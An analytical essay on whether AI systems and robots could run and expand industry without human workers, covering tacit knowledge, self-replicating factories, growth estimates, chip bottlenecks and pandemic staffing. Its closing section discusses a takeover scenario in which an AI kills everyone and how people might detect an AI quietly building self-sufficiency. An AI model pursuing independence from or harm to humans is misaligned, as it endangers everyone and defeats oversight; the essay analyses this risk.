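A robot that could handle any tool would still need knowledge of what to do with it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that skilled people use but have not written down, because they never had to or don't know they have it.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied unwritten know-how in the early 1970s, when British laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser invented in Canada. Physicists had published descriptions of the laser, but Collins found that everyone who made one work had been in contact with someone who had already built one. For example, one electrical lead had to be short. Some physicists got this right by copying the layout of a working laser, without knowing that the length mattered.

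The United States lost such knowledge about Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it until 1989. In 2000, the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the plant had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The resulting problems delayed the programme by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost.

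Even after engineers reconstructed the process, some of the new material was faulty. According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original raw material had contained an essential impurity, which a modern cleaning step was removing. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded this or told anyone.

TSMC's first modern fab in Arizona suggests that a company can transfer tacit knowledge while its experts are still available, but mostly by moving people. TSMC announced the fab in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough people with the skills to install the equipment. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan and trained American engineers in its Taiwanese fabs, some for a year or more. In 2024, about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come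 from Taiwan. Production began late that year, and a TSMC executive said early yields were slightly higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

### If every chip worker vanished

Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which setting prevents a particular fault on a particular machine. AI systems that took over without learning these things would face the same difficulty.

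Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on this work, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra also argues that AI systems may become so good at learning that they can read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Training an AI system beforehand on recordings of technicians at work could capture more than a manual does. The system might reproduce habits that the technicians couldn't describe, such as keeping a lead short. But it could learn only from what the sensors recorded. A video would miss the force on a wrench, as Brooks would point out, and no recording of the workers' movements would have revealed the impurity in Fogbank.

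Companies also need a reason to pay for the training. Lee doubts that replacing fab workers would bring large gains, since fabs have probably automated most routine tasks already and employ people largely to deal with malfunctions. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more fabs than the industry can now staff. The delay in Arizona supports her, because a company that could copy its technicians' skills into software could have sent fewer of them across the Pacific. But TSMC guards its methods closely, so it might own the systems that learned them and not let anyone else use them.

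Some early evidence suggests that robots can learn by trial. Further practice raised the carrot robot's success under unfamiliar conditions from 32 to 68 percent. People also talked π0.7 through new jobs, such as loading an air fryer, and the developers then used those instructions to train it to do the jobs alone. AI systems could also share what they learn, so that a fault solved in one fab would not have to be solved again in another.

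Picking up a carrot takes seconds, but a test wafer can take months to pass through a fab, and a bad experiment may damage a machine that is hard to replace. More intelligence would help a system choose better experiments, but the wafers would not move much faster. Recovering lost knowledge can also take years. After deciding to refurbish the warheads, the United States took about eight years to produce Fogbank again, even with some records and plenty of money. Part of that time went into building a new plant, so lost knowledge doesn't account for the whole delay.

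Cotra's first reply is weaker for the firms that supply the fabs. Collier asked who would train an AI system on the many obscure components further up the supply chain, where there is less money to be made. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn most of those jobs, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. That may work for tasks that resemble one another, but general training is likely to miss a setting that matters on only one type of machine. Even ASML, which has strong reasons to preserve its knowledge, has had to reverse-engineer some of its own parts from the 1990s.

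## Whether an automated industry could rebuild itself

Robots that repair and build one another still need steel, bearings, chips and electricity, and the factories that supply these things wear out too. To run without people indefinitely, an industry would have to make everything it wears out. Recent calculations suggest that such an industry could double in size about once a year, but they assume that robots can do all the work and that no essential part is missing. The engineers who first designed such a system in detail did not expect it to make all its own parts.

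### A machine that copies itself, and a factory on the Moon

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. He imagined a machine surrounded by a large supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and cutting tools. The machine would have a constructor that can build any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller, and a description of these three components.

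1. The controller passes the description to the constructor, which builds a second constructor, copier and controller from the loose parts.
2. The copier duplicates the description.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on.

The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as something to copy. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would make it endless. Biologists found some years later that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

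Von Neumann showed that self-reproduction is logically possible, but his machine finds its parts ready-made. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study team took on the harder problem of making the parts from rock. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), describes a "seed" factory of about 100 tonnes that rockets would deliver to the Moon. Robots would pave a site with melted lunar soil and dig up more soil for a chemical plant to separate into useful elements. Workshops would turn these into parts for more robots and workshops, all running on sunlight. The team wanted the factory to produce its own weight in equipment in about a year.

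They estimated that it could make 90 to 96 percent of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth, mostly as light parts that are hard to make, such as chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A factory that made most of its own parts would greatly reduce imports from Earth at first, but the imports would grow as the factory copied itself. If one 100-tonne factory became two, and the number kept doubling every year for ten years, there would be 1,023 new factories. They would need about 4,100 tonnes of parts from Earth if 96 percent of each factory's mass could be made without imports, and about 10,200 tonnes if only 90 percent could.

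### Why 95 percent can be too little

Suppose a factory can make 95 kilograms of a 100-kilogram robot, including the frame, motors, wiring and battery, but not the remaining 5 kilograms of bearings and chips. The factory's closure is 95 percent by weight, yet it can't make a working robot without bearings and chips from outside. Measuring closure by weight gives a steel frame far more importance than a chip, although the robot needs both.

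The last few percent also tend to need the most equipment. The balls in a good bearing have to be round to within a fraction of a micrometre, so the factory needs hard steel, fine grinding machines, and even more precise gauges. Chips are a more extreme case. ASML's newest lithography machine weighs 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as the entire lunar seed, and a fab needs hundreds of other tools. Raising closure from 95 to 100 percent could therefore require a system many times larger.

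The lunar factory could order its missing parts from Earth, but if people were gone, an industry on Earth would have only the stocks they left behind. How long these lasted would depend mainly on whether the industry was growing. Suppose it has a million machines and 10 million sets of chips, and each new machine needs one set.

| Aim | 10 million sets last | 100 million sets last |
|---|---|---|
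| Replace a tenth of the machines each year | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Double the number of machines each year | 3.5 years | 6.7 years |

Real chips might not last that long in storage. A large stock could still support a stable industry for a long time, but having ten times as many chips would give a rapidly growing industry only about three more years. An industry that keeps doubling therefore needs to make every essential part almost from the beginning.

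### How an industry grows by building itself

If an industry can make all its parts, its growth depends on how much capital (equipment and buildings) it needs and how quickly it can produce more. Economists can calculate this from an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. In a simple version,

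x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A gives the goods that industries use up for each dollar of output, such as electricity or ore. B gives the capital they need for each dollar of yearly output, d is the share of that capital that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. Nobody consumes any of the output, so all of it goes into current production, replacing worn-out capital or adding new capital.

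Suppose, for illustration, that an economy has only two industries, energy and machines, and that a tenth of its capital wears out each year (d = 0.1). With energy first and machines second,

A = [[0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.2]]

B = [[0, 0], [1.0, 0.5]]

Each dollar of energy uses up 10 cents of energy and 10 cents of machine parts, and each dollar of machines uses up 20 cents of each. Producing a dollar of energy a year takes a dollar's worth of installed machines, and producing a dollar of machines a year takes 50 cents' worth. If E and M are the outputs of energy and machines, the energy row gives

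E = 0.1E + 0.2M, so M = 4.5E

The economy grows fastest when it makes 4.5 times as much machinery as energy. If E is 1, machine output is 4.5, and production uses up 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 of it. The remaining 3.5 can replace or add to the capital, which is 1.0 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 3.25. So

g + 0.1 = 3.5 / 3.25 = 1.08

and g is about 0.98 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so output doubles every ln(2)/g years, or about eight and a half months.

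If every industry needs twice as much capital, the same 3.5 has to maintain and expand a stock of 6.5. Then g + 0.1 = 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54, so g falls to about 0.44 and the doubling time rises to 19 months. Running the machines for more hours a week raises g, because each machine then produces more.

Installation delays also slow growth. If each new machine takes half a year to install, the economy has to build enough machines now for its larger size six months later. This in effect multiplies B by e^(g/2), which lowers the growth rate in the example from 0.98 to 0.67.

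### Binder's estimate for the United States

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. He used official tables of 398 industries in 2017 and kept their production methods, but assumed that machines do all the work.

Binder first treats labour as free, then adds the cost of computing and, for physical jobs, of robot bodies at $30,000 each. A robot that works almost around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks. If his central estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain is right, one eight-GPU server replaces more than a hundred workers. He then doubles the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, adds average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, and finally sets aside some output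 for people to consume. The table gives the annual growth rate after each step.

| Costs included | Current working hours | Round the clock, with normal stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Harder mining and energy supply | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

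If none of the output is consumed, it doubles in 1.2 years when factories run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and in nine months when they never stop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the two. Allowing for consumption lengthens the doubling times to about 2.2 and 1.2 years, respectively. A coarser calculation for 18 rich countries, also with free labour, gave broadly similar results, so the speed doesn't seem to depend on conditions specific to America.

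Costs could matter more than Binder's essay suggests. Binder writes that making robots and chips ten times as expensive would not significantly affect growth, but in the original post this change lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards.

The allowance for energy may also be too small. Binder estimates that building four times today's capital would largely exhaust the world's oil. In a separate test, he replaced fossil fuels with electricity, and growth fell from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, before accounting for any delays. In the comments, Binder agreed with a reader who objected that four hours is not nearly enough. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would therefore probably take closer to two years than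 one to double, as his essay also says.

### The smaller economy that remains

The economy in this calculation puts all its output into growth, so construction rises from 5 percent of output today to 20 percent, and machinery from 1 percent to 17. Consumer goods and most services almost disappear. Robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent.

This shortens the list of jobs that machines have to learn. The economy needs many welders, machinists and builders, but no waiters, teachers or lawyers. By Binder's count, somewhat more than half of the remaining tasks are unnecessary or can be done remotely, such as keeping records and ordering supplies. Another 6 percent are driving or operating machines, and 8 percent are inspecting things and reading instruments.

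The last 33 percent of the work requires movement and manual skill. About half of this manual work is in factories and a third is outdoors. The rest, about 6 percent of all the work, is installation, maintenance and repair, which Binder considers the hardest part to automate. He guesses that if the attempt began today, machines would fail at a few percent of tasks, especially work done by feel where the robot can't see. These tasks are a small share of the labour, but they may be essential, like the bearings and chips that make up 5 percent of a robot's weight.

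### Another route to about a year

In May 2025 Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had already estimated a doubling time of about a year in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the note. Davidson and Hadshar also assume that AI systems control the machines and that the machines are no better than today's. They point out that a single robot probably couldn't copy itself, but a whole set of factories might.

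Their preferred method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing adds value each year equal to about half the value of its physical capital, so it would take about two years to match the value of that capital. Running the factories day and night and managing them better could cut this to a year or less.

The second method is to calculate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year would do so in five months. Davidson and Hadshar raise this estimate to between one and two years, because the robots would need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. They then lower it to about a year, because AI could cheaply do the office work that now adds to a robot's cost.

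The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and both estimates rely on the same kind of American accounts. Neither estimate shows that an industry without people could make every part it needs.

Davidson and Hadshar also use biology to estimate the eventual limit on how fast an automated industry could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* thought even this limit was too slow, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Animals show that complicated things can reproduce quickly, but they can do so because each cell makes most of its own machinery from simple chemicals. A robot's parts come from thousands of separate factories, and nobody knows how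 to build a robot that grows the way an animal does.

### If some work still needs people

Both estimates assume full automation. Binder argues that a few tasks that couldn't be automated would not slow growth much at first, because people freed from other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, that growth would take about five years, and he expects AI to be able to do the remaining tasks by then.

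This reasonably answers the question of growth, although it assumes that office workers can retrain as, say, power-line repairers and move to where the work is. The answer doesn't work for an industry with no people. If the one task machines can't do is changing a seal that every pump needs, the pumps eventually stop, however well the machines do the other 19 tasks.

Binder similarly thinks that slow adoption of robots by companies, or government restrictions on them, would delay the boom but not prevent it, because any country that allowed the robots would grow much richer than its rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum user who posted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the calculations show that such growth is possible but show "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, since nobody can predict from an input-output table whether engineers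 will manage to automate the work.

### Single suppliers inside a sector

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a table of 398 industries, but its figures for capital cover only about 70 broader groups, so it gives each industry the average for its group. The American accounts put chipmaking in the computers and electronics group. The calculation therefore gives a fab the same capital per dollar of output as a plant that assembles computers, although real fabs need far more. The tables also describe 2017, before chipmakers began using EUV machines in volume production.

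Sector averages can also hide a shortage of a single part. If one supplier makes something that every chip needs and nobody can replace, chip output can't grow faster than that supplier's output for long, however small its share of costs. China's 2025 restrictions on magnets nearly shut down American carmaking, according to a speaker in the Hoover Institution's *Chokepoints and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, and later that year China also cut off a fairly ordinary type of chip that carmakers needed.

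Binder uses a related rule in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The time a sector's capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything it buys from other sectors, limits how fast the whole economy can grow. He finds that energy production sets the tightest limit, but the same logic should apply to a single supplier within a sector. ASML's plans would raise its EUV capacity by about 30 percent a year after 2026. At that rate, output would take 2.6 years to double, more than twice as long as in Binder's main estimate.

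A reader suggested that chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, and that making more of them in advance could compensate for long delays. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector. The reader still thought chips could become the limit, perhaps only after the fourth doubling.

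Chip supply might not become a problem until late, by Binder's figures. If one server replaces 130 workers, replacing 100 million workers takes about 770,000 servers, or 6 million accelerators, no more than chipmakers now produce in a year. Chip output could therefore be sufficient at first without growing. But his estimate of how much computing matches a human brain spans four orders of magnitude. If the true figure is 100 times his central one, replacing the same workforce takes 600 million accelerators, and chips become a problem almost immediately.

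*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even if AI did all the engineering, ASML would be limited to roughly its present output of EUV machines, with waits of 12 to 18 months. But this assumes there are no humanoid robots, so it fits the years before full automation better than the economy Binder describes. Robots could eventually build more mirror and laser factories, but they would first have to learn what workers in the existing factories know.

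### Changing what the economy makes

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the two-industry example, an economy that started with equal outputs of energy and machines would first have to expand its machine production. The American economy has a similar problem on a much larger scale, because it makes many consumer goods and comparatively little metal and machinery.

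The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the fastest way to make the change without lowering anyone's living standards. Binder measures progress by energy output, because every industry needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. With factories running around the clock and no building delays, energy output takes 2.4 years to double. If half of all output goes into investment and new capital takes half a year to become useful, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. With 30 percent investment and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

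Scrapping shops and offices for their materials would save at most a few months, because most are still in use and few of their parts would be useful in a steelworks. The size of the initial investment matters less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, total output doubles in about five years if 13 percent of the economy's output goes into automated factories, and in about twelve years if only 0.1 percent does.

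Even these figures may underestimate the difficulty of supplying electricity, because the model has no separate limit for the rotor forgings and single-crystal blades that already delay deliveries of gas turbines. Solar power would avoid those parts, but with enough storage it needs more capital. Binder replies that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition. He also considers it conservative to assume today's production methods, because companies designed them around human workers.

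### Whether simpler chips would help

An industry that can't make the most advanced parts might get by with simpler ones. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that EUV production might be hard to expand quickly, while production of older types of chip would be much easier to expand. How much the industry would lose by falling back on older technology depends on how old the technology is.

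Giving up EUV alone would be a fairly small loss. Nvidia's A100 accelerator, from 2020, can be made without it. Its successor, the H100, is rated at about 3.2 times as many calculations a second and uses 1.75 times as much power. An industry using A100s would therefore need about three times as many accelerators and nearly twice as much electricity for the same computing. Some of the H100's advantage comes from better design, which an industry could keep while using older machines. It would no longer need EUV light sources, EUV mirrors or the machines that inspect EUV masks. But it would still need advanced packaging, high-bandwidth memory and the best DUV machines, which only ASML and Nikon make.

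Going back to the technology of the mid-1990s would remove the need for more of these specialised suppliers, but chips would be far larger and use far more energy. If a chip's features were ten times as wide, the same circuit would cover 100 times the area. A circuit that now takes up 8 square centimetres would need more than a whole 300-millimetre wafer. Each switch would also have about ten times the electrical capacitance and run at about three times the voltage. Energy per switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it would be about 10 × 3² = 90 times as high.

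In Binder's calculation, computing takes about 92 watts for each worker replaced (a 12-kilowatt server divided by 130). At ninety times that power, each worker replaced would take 8.3 kilowatts, and replacing 100 million would take 830 gigawatts. Average American electricity use is a little under 500 gigawatts. Slow memory would also limit older chips. Google's first AI chip, built in 2015 with 28-nanometre technology, could do 92 trillion simple operations a second, but it read its main memory about a hundred times more slowly than an H100 does.

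Even simple chips depend on other industries. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made a chip with 100 transistors in his parents' garage, compared with about 54 billion in an A100. But he bought the silicon wafers and chemicals, and much of his equipment was second-hand. A simpler fab still needs pure silicon, clean gases, vacuum pumps and accurate gauges. Older fabs are also less automated than new ones, so a system without people would have to build new, automated fabs to make older types of chips.

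Mixing simple and advanced chips seems more promising. Motor controllers and sensors can already use fairly simple chips, so an automated industry could make those first and save its stock of advanced accelerators for running AI systems. It could also simplify other parts by changing their materials. Aluminium can replace copper in most motors and transformers if the machines are made about 1.3 times larger, and many batteries already work without cobalt. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths but are much weaker than rare-earth magnets.

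Each of these changes makes equipment bulkier or less efficient, which raises B and slows growth. But an industry can survive without doubling every year. In the two-industry example, B could increase almost elevenfold before the economy began to shrink. Simpler technology could therefore be worth using even if it were very inefficient, provided that it allowed the industry to make every essential part.

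## How many people the system still needs, and when it might need none

Simpler parts might one day help machines keep themselves running, but today's AI systems still need people. Ajeya Cotra guesses tens of millions, though nobody has made a proper count. Pandemics offer some evidence of how many are needed, because they remove workers without damaging equipment. In 2020, small crews ran grids and nuclear power stations for weeks or months, but they did so partly by postponing maintenance that takes many more people.

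### Grid operators who lived at work

On 23 March 2020, 37 employees of New York's grid operator, NYISO, moved into trailers at its two control centres to avoid catching Covid-19. They stayed for eight weeks. NYISO's *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) lists 31 operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers, all volunteers. Staff at one site worked days and those at the other worked nights.

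Only seven of the 37 were on duty at any one time, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. A post staffed day and night requires 168 hours of work a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. Seven such posts require 1,176 hours a week, so the 31 operators in New York worked about 38 hours each if they filled all seven. At 60 hours a week, 20 operators would have been enough, but with nobody in reserve.

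Reserve operators matter because a new operator needs months of training, as Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* explains. If the infection had spread to both control rooms, local utilities would have helped to run the grid (Northey and Iaconangelo (2020)). PJM's *Best Practices for Control Centers to Limit the Spread of the Coronavirus* suggests, as a last resort, a separate "dirty" control room for dispatchers who have tested positive but feel well.

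The New York crew also depended on people outside, who delivered its food, ran the power stations and repaired the lines. One local utility, National Grid, had another 200 employees living at its own control centres for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic*. Unusually low electricity demand made some days easier, but it also raised the voltage, which operators had to work to bring down. The eight weeks therefore show only how few people can staff a control room, which is one part of keeping a grid going.

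### Nuclear plants with missing staff

Nuclear power stations have stricter staffing limits because regulators make them shut down if they can't fill the posts that safety requires. In March 2020 the French operator EDF told Benjamin Mallet of Reuters that its plants could run for three months with 25 percent fewer staff, or for two to three weeks with 40 percent fewer. *Continued safe operation of nuclear power generation plants during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Farrar, Cihlář and colleagues, 2020) lists European precautions such as keeping reserve teams in quarantine and renewing the licences of retired operators.

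EDF's figures come from a plan. The company declined to say how many of its staff were absent, so it isn't clear how close it came to either limit.

Maintenance suffered first. A reactor typically stops every 12 to 24 months to refuel, and several hundred extra workers arrive to do inspections and repairs that can't be done while it is running. Many are contractors, and some of the specialists come from abroad. According to the French nuclear regulator, ASN, travel restrictions in the spring of 2020 severely reduced EDF's ability to do this work. EDF allowed more time for every scheduled stoppage and postponed or cancelled some.

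EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2020* attributes 32.9 terawatt-hours of lost nuclear output that year to the pandemic, about 9 percent of its 2019 production. The loss came partly from lower demand and partly from disrupted maintenance. A plant with a quarter of its staff away may run as well in the eleventh week as in the first, even as overdue repairs accumulate.

### Planning for a worse pandemic

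Covid-19 kept a fairly small share of essential workers at home. In the 2000s the US government had advised employers to plan for up to 40 percent of staff to be absent for about two weeks at the peak of an influenza pandemic. *National Population, Economic, and Infrastructure Impacts of Pandemic Influenza with Strategic Recommendations*, a federal modelling project, set out to simulate how such shortages would affect energy, telecommunications and transport. The modelled absences included people who were ill, parents at home with sick children, and employees who stayed away out of fear.

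During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–2016, rice yields in Liberia fell by 12 percent, and by up to 25 percent in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) cite this case in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, a study of diseases that would be both very deadly and very infectious. They estimate that the United States could not quickly distribute nearly enough good respirators to the workers who provide food, water and other basic needs, so they recommend planning to house key workers on site, as New York did.

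Their study covers only the first three months and mostly leaves out industries further up the supply chain, assuming these could restart later. That assumption is reasonable for a pandemic, since most people would survive and go back to work. But because of these limits, even research on extreme worker absence barely covers what would happen after spare parts ran out.

### Counting the workforce

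Pandemic planners have tried to count essential workers, with very different results. NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure, asked each sector which employees it could not do without (NIAC, 2007). The other two counts in the table appear in the study by Mulhall and colleagues.

| American workers | Number |
|---|---|
| Most critical employees, as named by each sector | over 12 million |
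| All critical employees, as named by each sector | nearly 17 million |
| Workers needed for society to function who can't work from home | up to about 45 million |
| Essential workers under Covid-19 orders | 55 million |

None of these counts separates the people who support AI from those who support everyone else. One way to do that is to follow the money. Suppose a firm employs l people for every million dollars of orders and spends a share a of its income on supplies. If its suppliers, and their suppliers, all do the same, the total number of jobs per million dollars is

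l + l × a + l × a² + … = l / (1 − a)

If l is 2 and a is 0.6, the firm provides 2 jobs, its suppliers 1.2, their suppliers 0.72, and so on, for a total of 5. A real calculation would use an input-output table, with separate figures for each industry.

The four largest cloud companies are investing roughly $700 billion in 2026. If we assume, for illustration, that each $1 million pays for 5 job-years (a job-year is one person's work for one year), that investment pays for 3.5 million job-years.

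This count isn't the smallest crew that could keep AI running. It includes many people who are building new data centres, and the existing ones could run without them for years. But it includes only a fraction of the workers at shared suppliers. If AI buys 2 percent of a smelter's copper and the smelter has 1,000 employees, the method counts 20 of them, though the smelter might need 300 even at its lowest output. The count also leaves out most of the people who operate and repair what already exists, because their wages come from other budgets.

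It also excludes the society behind the workers, who need food, homes, doctors, and children who will eventually replace them. Mulhall and colleagues' upper figure of 45 million vital workers is 13.5 percent of the American population. If half of a population can work, 13.5 percent of the population provides everyone's basic needs, and all the remaining workers work for AI, then AI workers make up 36.5 percent of the population. A society with 3.5 million AI workers would therefore need 3.5 million / 0.365 = 9.6 million people.

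Cotra's guess of tens of millions is somewhat higher than the calculated figure. That figure would rise, perhaps by several times, if it included the full crews of shared suppliers and the workers who make the goods a society needs after its first three months on its own. Her guess therefore looks reasonable, although it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. In a 2026 conversation with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that it would never happen.

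Lee argues mainly from experience. Six years earlier he visited a university where small delivery robots from the company Starship carried lunches, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but most places still don't have its robots, and Lee couldn't name any missing technology that would explain why. Self-driving cars were similar. Ten years ago, he says, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99 percent of cases correctly, but nobody could predict when it would reach 99.99 percent, which meant a hundred times fewer mistakes.

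He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to a population of 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. He also suspects that human bodies have advantages that steel and plastic can't reproduce, such as fingers that heal. Engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but none that is both as efficient as a bird and able to land on a branch.

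Cotra thinks robots' minds hold them back more than their bodies do, and AI companies are improving minds fastest. In Planned Obsolescence she adds that once AI systems can do all the work, the AI industry will probably adopt them within a couple of years, because it faces few regulations and AI companies could take over suppliers that were slow to automate. She also sees a second route, in which extremely capable AI systems direct laboratory research and create microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this might work but thinks it could take decades. Experiments so far provide little evidence about this route, so estimates of its probability are mostly intuition.

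Ten years looks optimistic for the robot route. The top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for humanoid production at the end of 2030 is 10 million a year. At that rate, making 100 million would take ten years, although output would probably keep rising. Cotra's estimate that adoption would take a couple of years also seems to fit chip design and data centres better than mines and refineries, because AI companies would first have to buy the mines and refineries and learn to run them.

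Lee's examples have weaknesses too. Delivering lunches is much less profitable than making chips, so it attracts less investment. Waymo's slow progress came mostly before the recent improvements in general-purpose AI.

### A small workforce with earpieces

Cotra suggests that a weaker milestone might come first, in which AI systems do all the thinking and perhaps a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do whatever the machines can't. Lee agrees that AI could direct a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace everyone, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand people were enough, he points out, the AI systems could instead use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them.

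Cotra explained that she meant a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagreed, because some of the remaining jobs, such as logging and climbing telephone poles, are spread over long distances. Suppose the system has 20,000 mines, factories, power stations and other sites, and each needs one person available day and night. If covering each post takes five people, the system needs 100,000, even if they are rarely busy. If one travelling crew of five could look after ten sites, 10,000 people would be enough, but most breakdowns would have to wait for the crew to arrive.

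Instructions through an earpiece could let a beginner open the right valve or swap a server, but they would help less with splicing a high-voltage cable, which takes manual skill and years of training.

Both would watch how many humanoid robots manufacturers make and what the robots cost. Lee considers humanoids the most important sign. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that companies were automating 95 to 99 percent of each job and hiring people for the rest. Large numbers of cheap, reliable humanoids would shorten his forecast, even if their hands were poor.

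Cotra would count specialised machines as well. She would track how automated TSMC and the power industry become each year, and whether robotic hands improve. If general-purpose robot software stopped improving, she would expect the robot route to take longer.

The recent growth in humanoid production favours Cotra's view, though most of the robots don't do practical work yet. Even after they become useful, it may be hard to tell whether the system still needs people. Cotra expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody knows which of those jobs are essential. The only sure test would be to keep people out of the whole supply chain for years.

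### Asking language models for the date

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, used language models to try to estimate when AI might need no people. With ChatGPT's help, he listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive on its own, including self-repair, energy supply, resource acquisition and self-replication. He then had models rate from 1 to 5 how difficult each would be to achieve with different amounts of human help. He defined 2 as several years to a decade, 3 as a few decades, 4 as several decades to a century, and 5 as possibly more than a century.

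He did this five times, three times with versions of ChatGPT and twice with Google's Gemini. The table summarises the first four runs.

| Conditions | Time needed for most of the technologies |
|---|---|
| People help on site | Several decades |
| People help remotely | Just under a century |
| No people, on Earth | Several decades to over a century |
| No people, in space | Over a century |

Yamakawa concluded that AI would probably need more than a century to become independent without human help. But the fifth run, the second with Gemini, reversed the order, rating the technologies easiest to develop in space without people. Most of its ratings there were 2.5, which implies a few decades at most. Yamakawa discusses possible reasons, such as plentiful sunlight and fewer regulations. A simpler explanation is that Gemini's answers were unstable, since its other run gave the opposite order.

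The four runs that agree are weaker evidence than four independent experts would be. Language models learn from much of the same writing, so they can share mistakes. The models are also old. The first run used a version of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. The paper dates the Gemini runs to July 2023, months before Google released Gemini, so that date is probably a misprint. In the printed English prompt, the conditions for Earth and space have identical wording.

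Separate ratings would be hard to turn into a date even if each one were right. If AI needs all 21 technologies, the date depends on the slowest one. Suppose each has a 90 percent chance of being ready by some year. If the chances are independent, there is only an 11 percent chance that all 21 will be ready by then (0.9²¹).

Yamakawa himself warns against trusting the predictions too much. The ratings are more useful as a list of what to investigate, and self-replication and resource acquisition plausibly belong near the top. A good test of the method would be to ask a model about technologies that matured after its training data ended and compare its answers with what happened.

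### Whether dependence protects people

If AI needs people, an AI system that killed everyone would also destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this argument in reply to a scenario in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". It notes that graphics processors last about five to seven years, and that making new ones depends on skills engineers learn through apprenticeship and experience. Electricity may be a tighter limit than the processors' lifetime, because most grids would probably fail within days or weeks if nobody ran them.

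An AI system might work out how to do everything itself, but it would have to try before it could be confident. The group argues that people could notice an AI system practising chipmaking or running its own grid more easily than they could tell whether it was hiding its intentions. The argument applies only to a system with long-term goals, since a system without them might not care whether it survived.

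One commenter objected that the post exaggerates these problems because it never considers how the AI could solve them. For example, a system that needed only a few thousand of today's processors could run for a long time on solar panels and stored spares. It would still need robots able to install the spares, so the objection weakens the argument but does not refute it.

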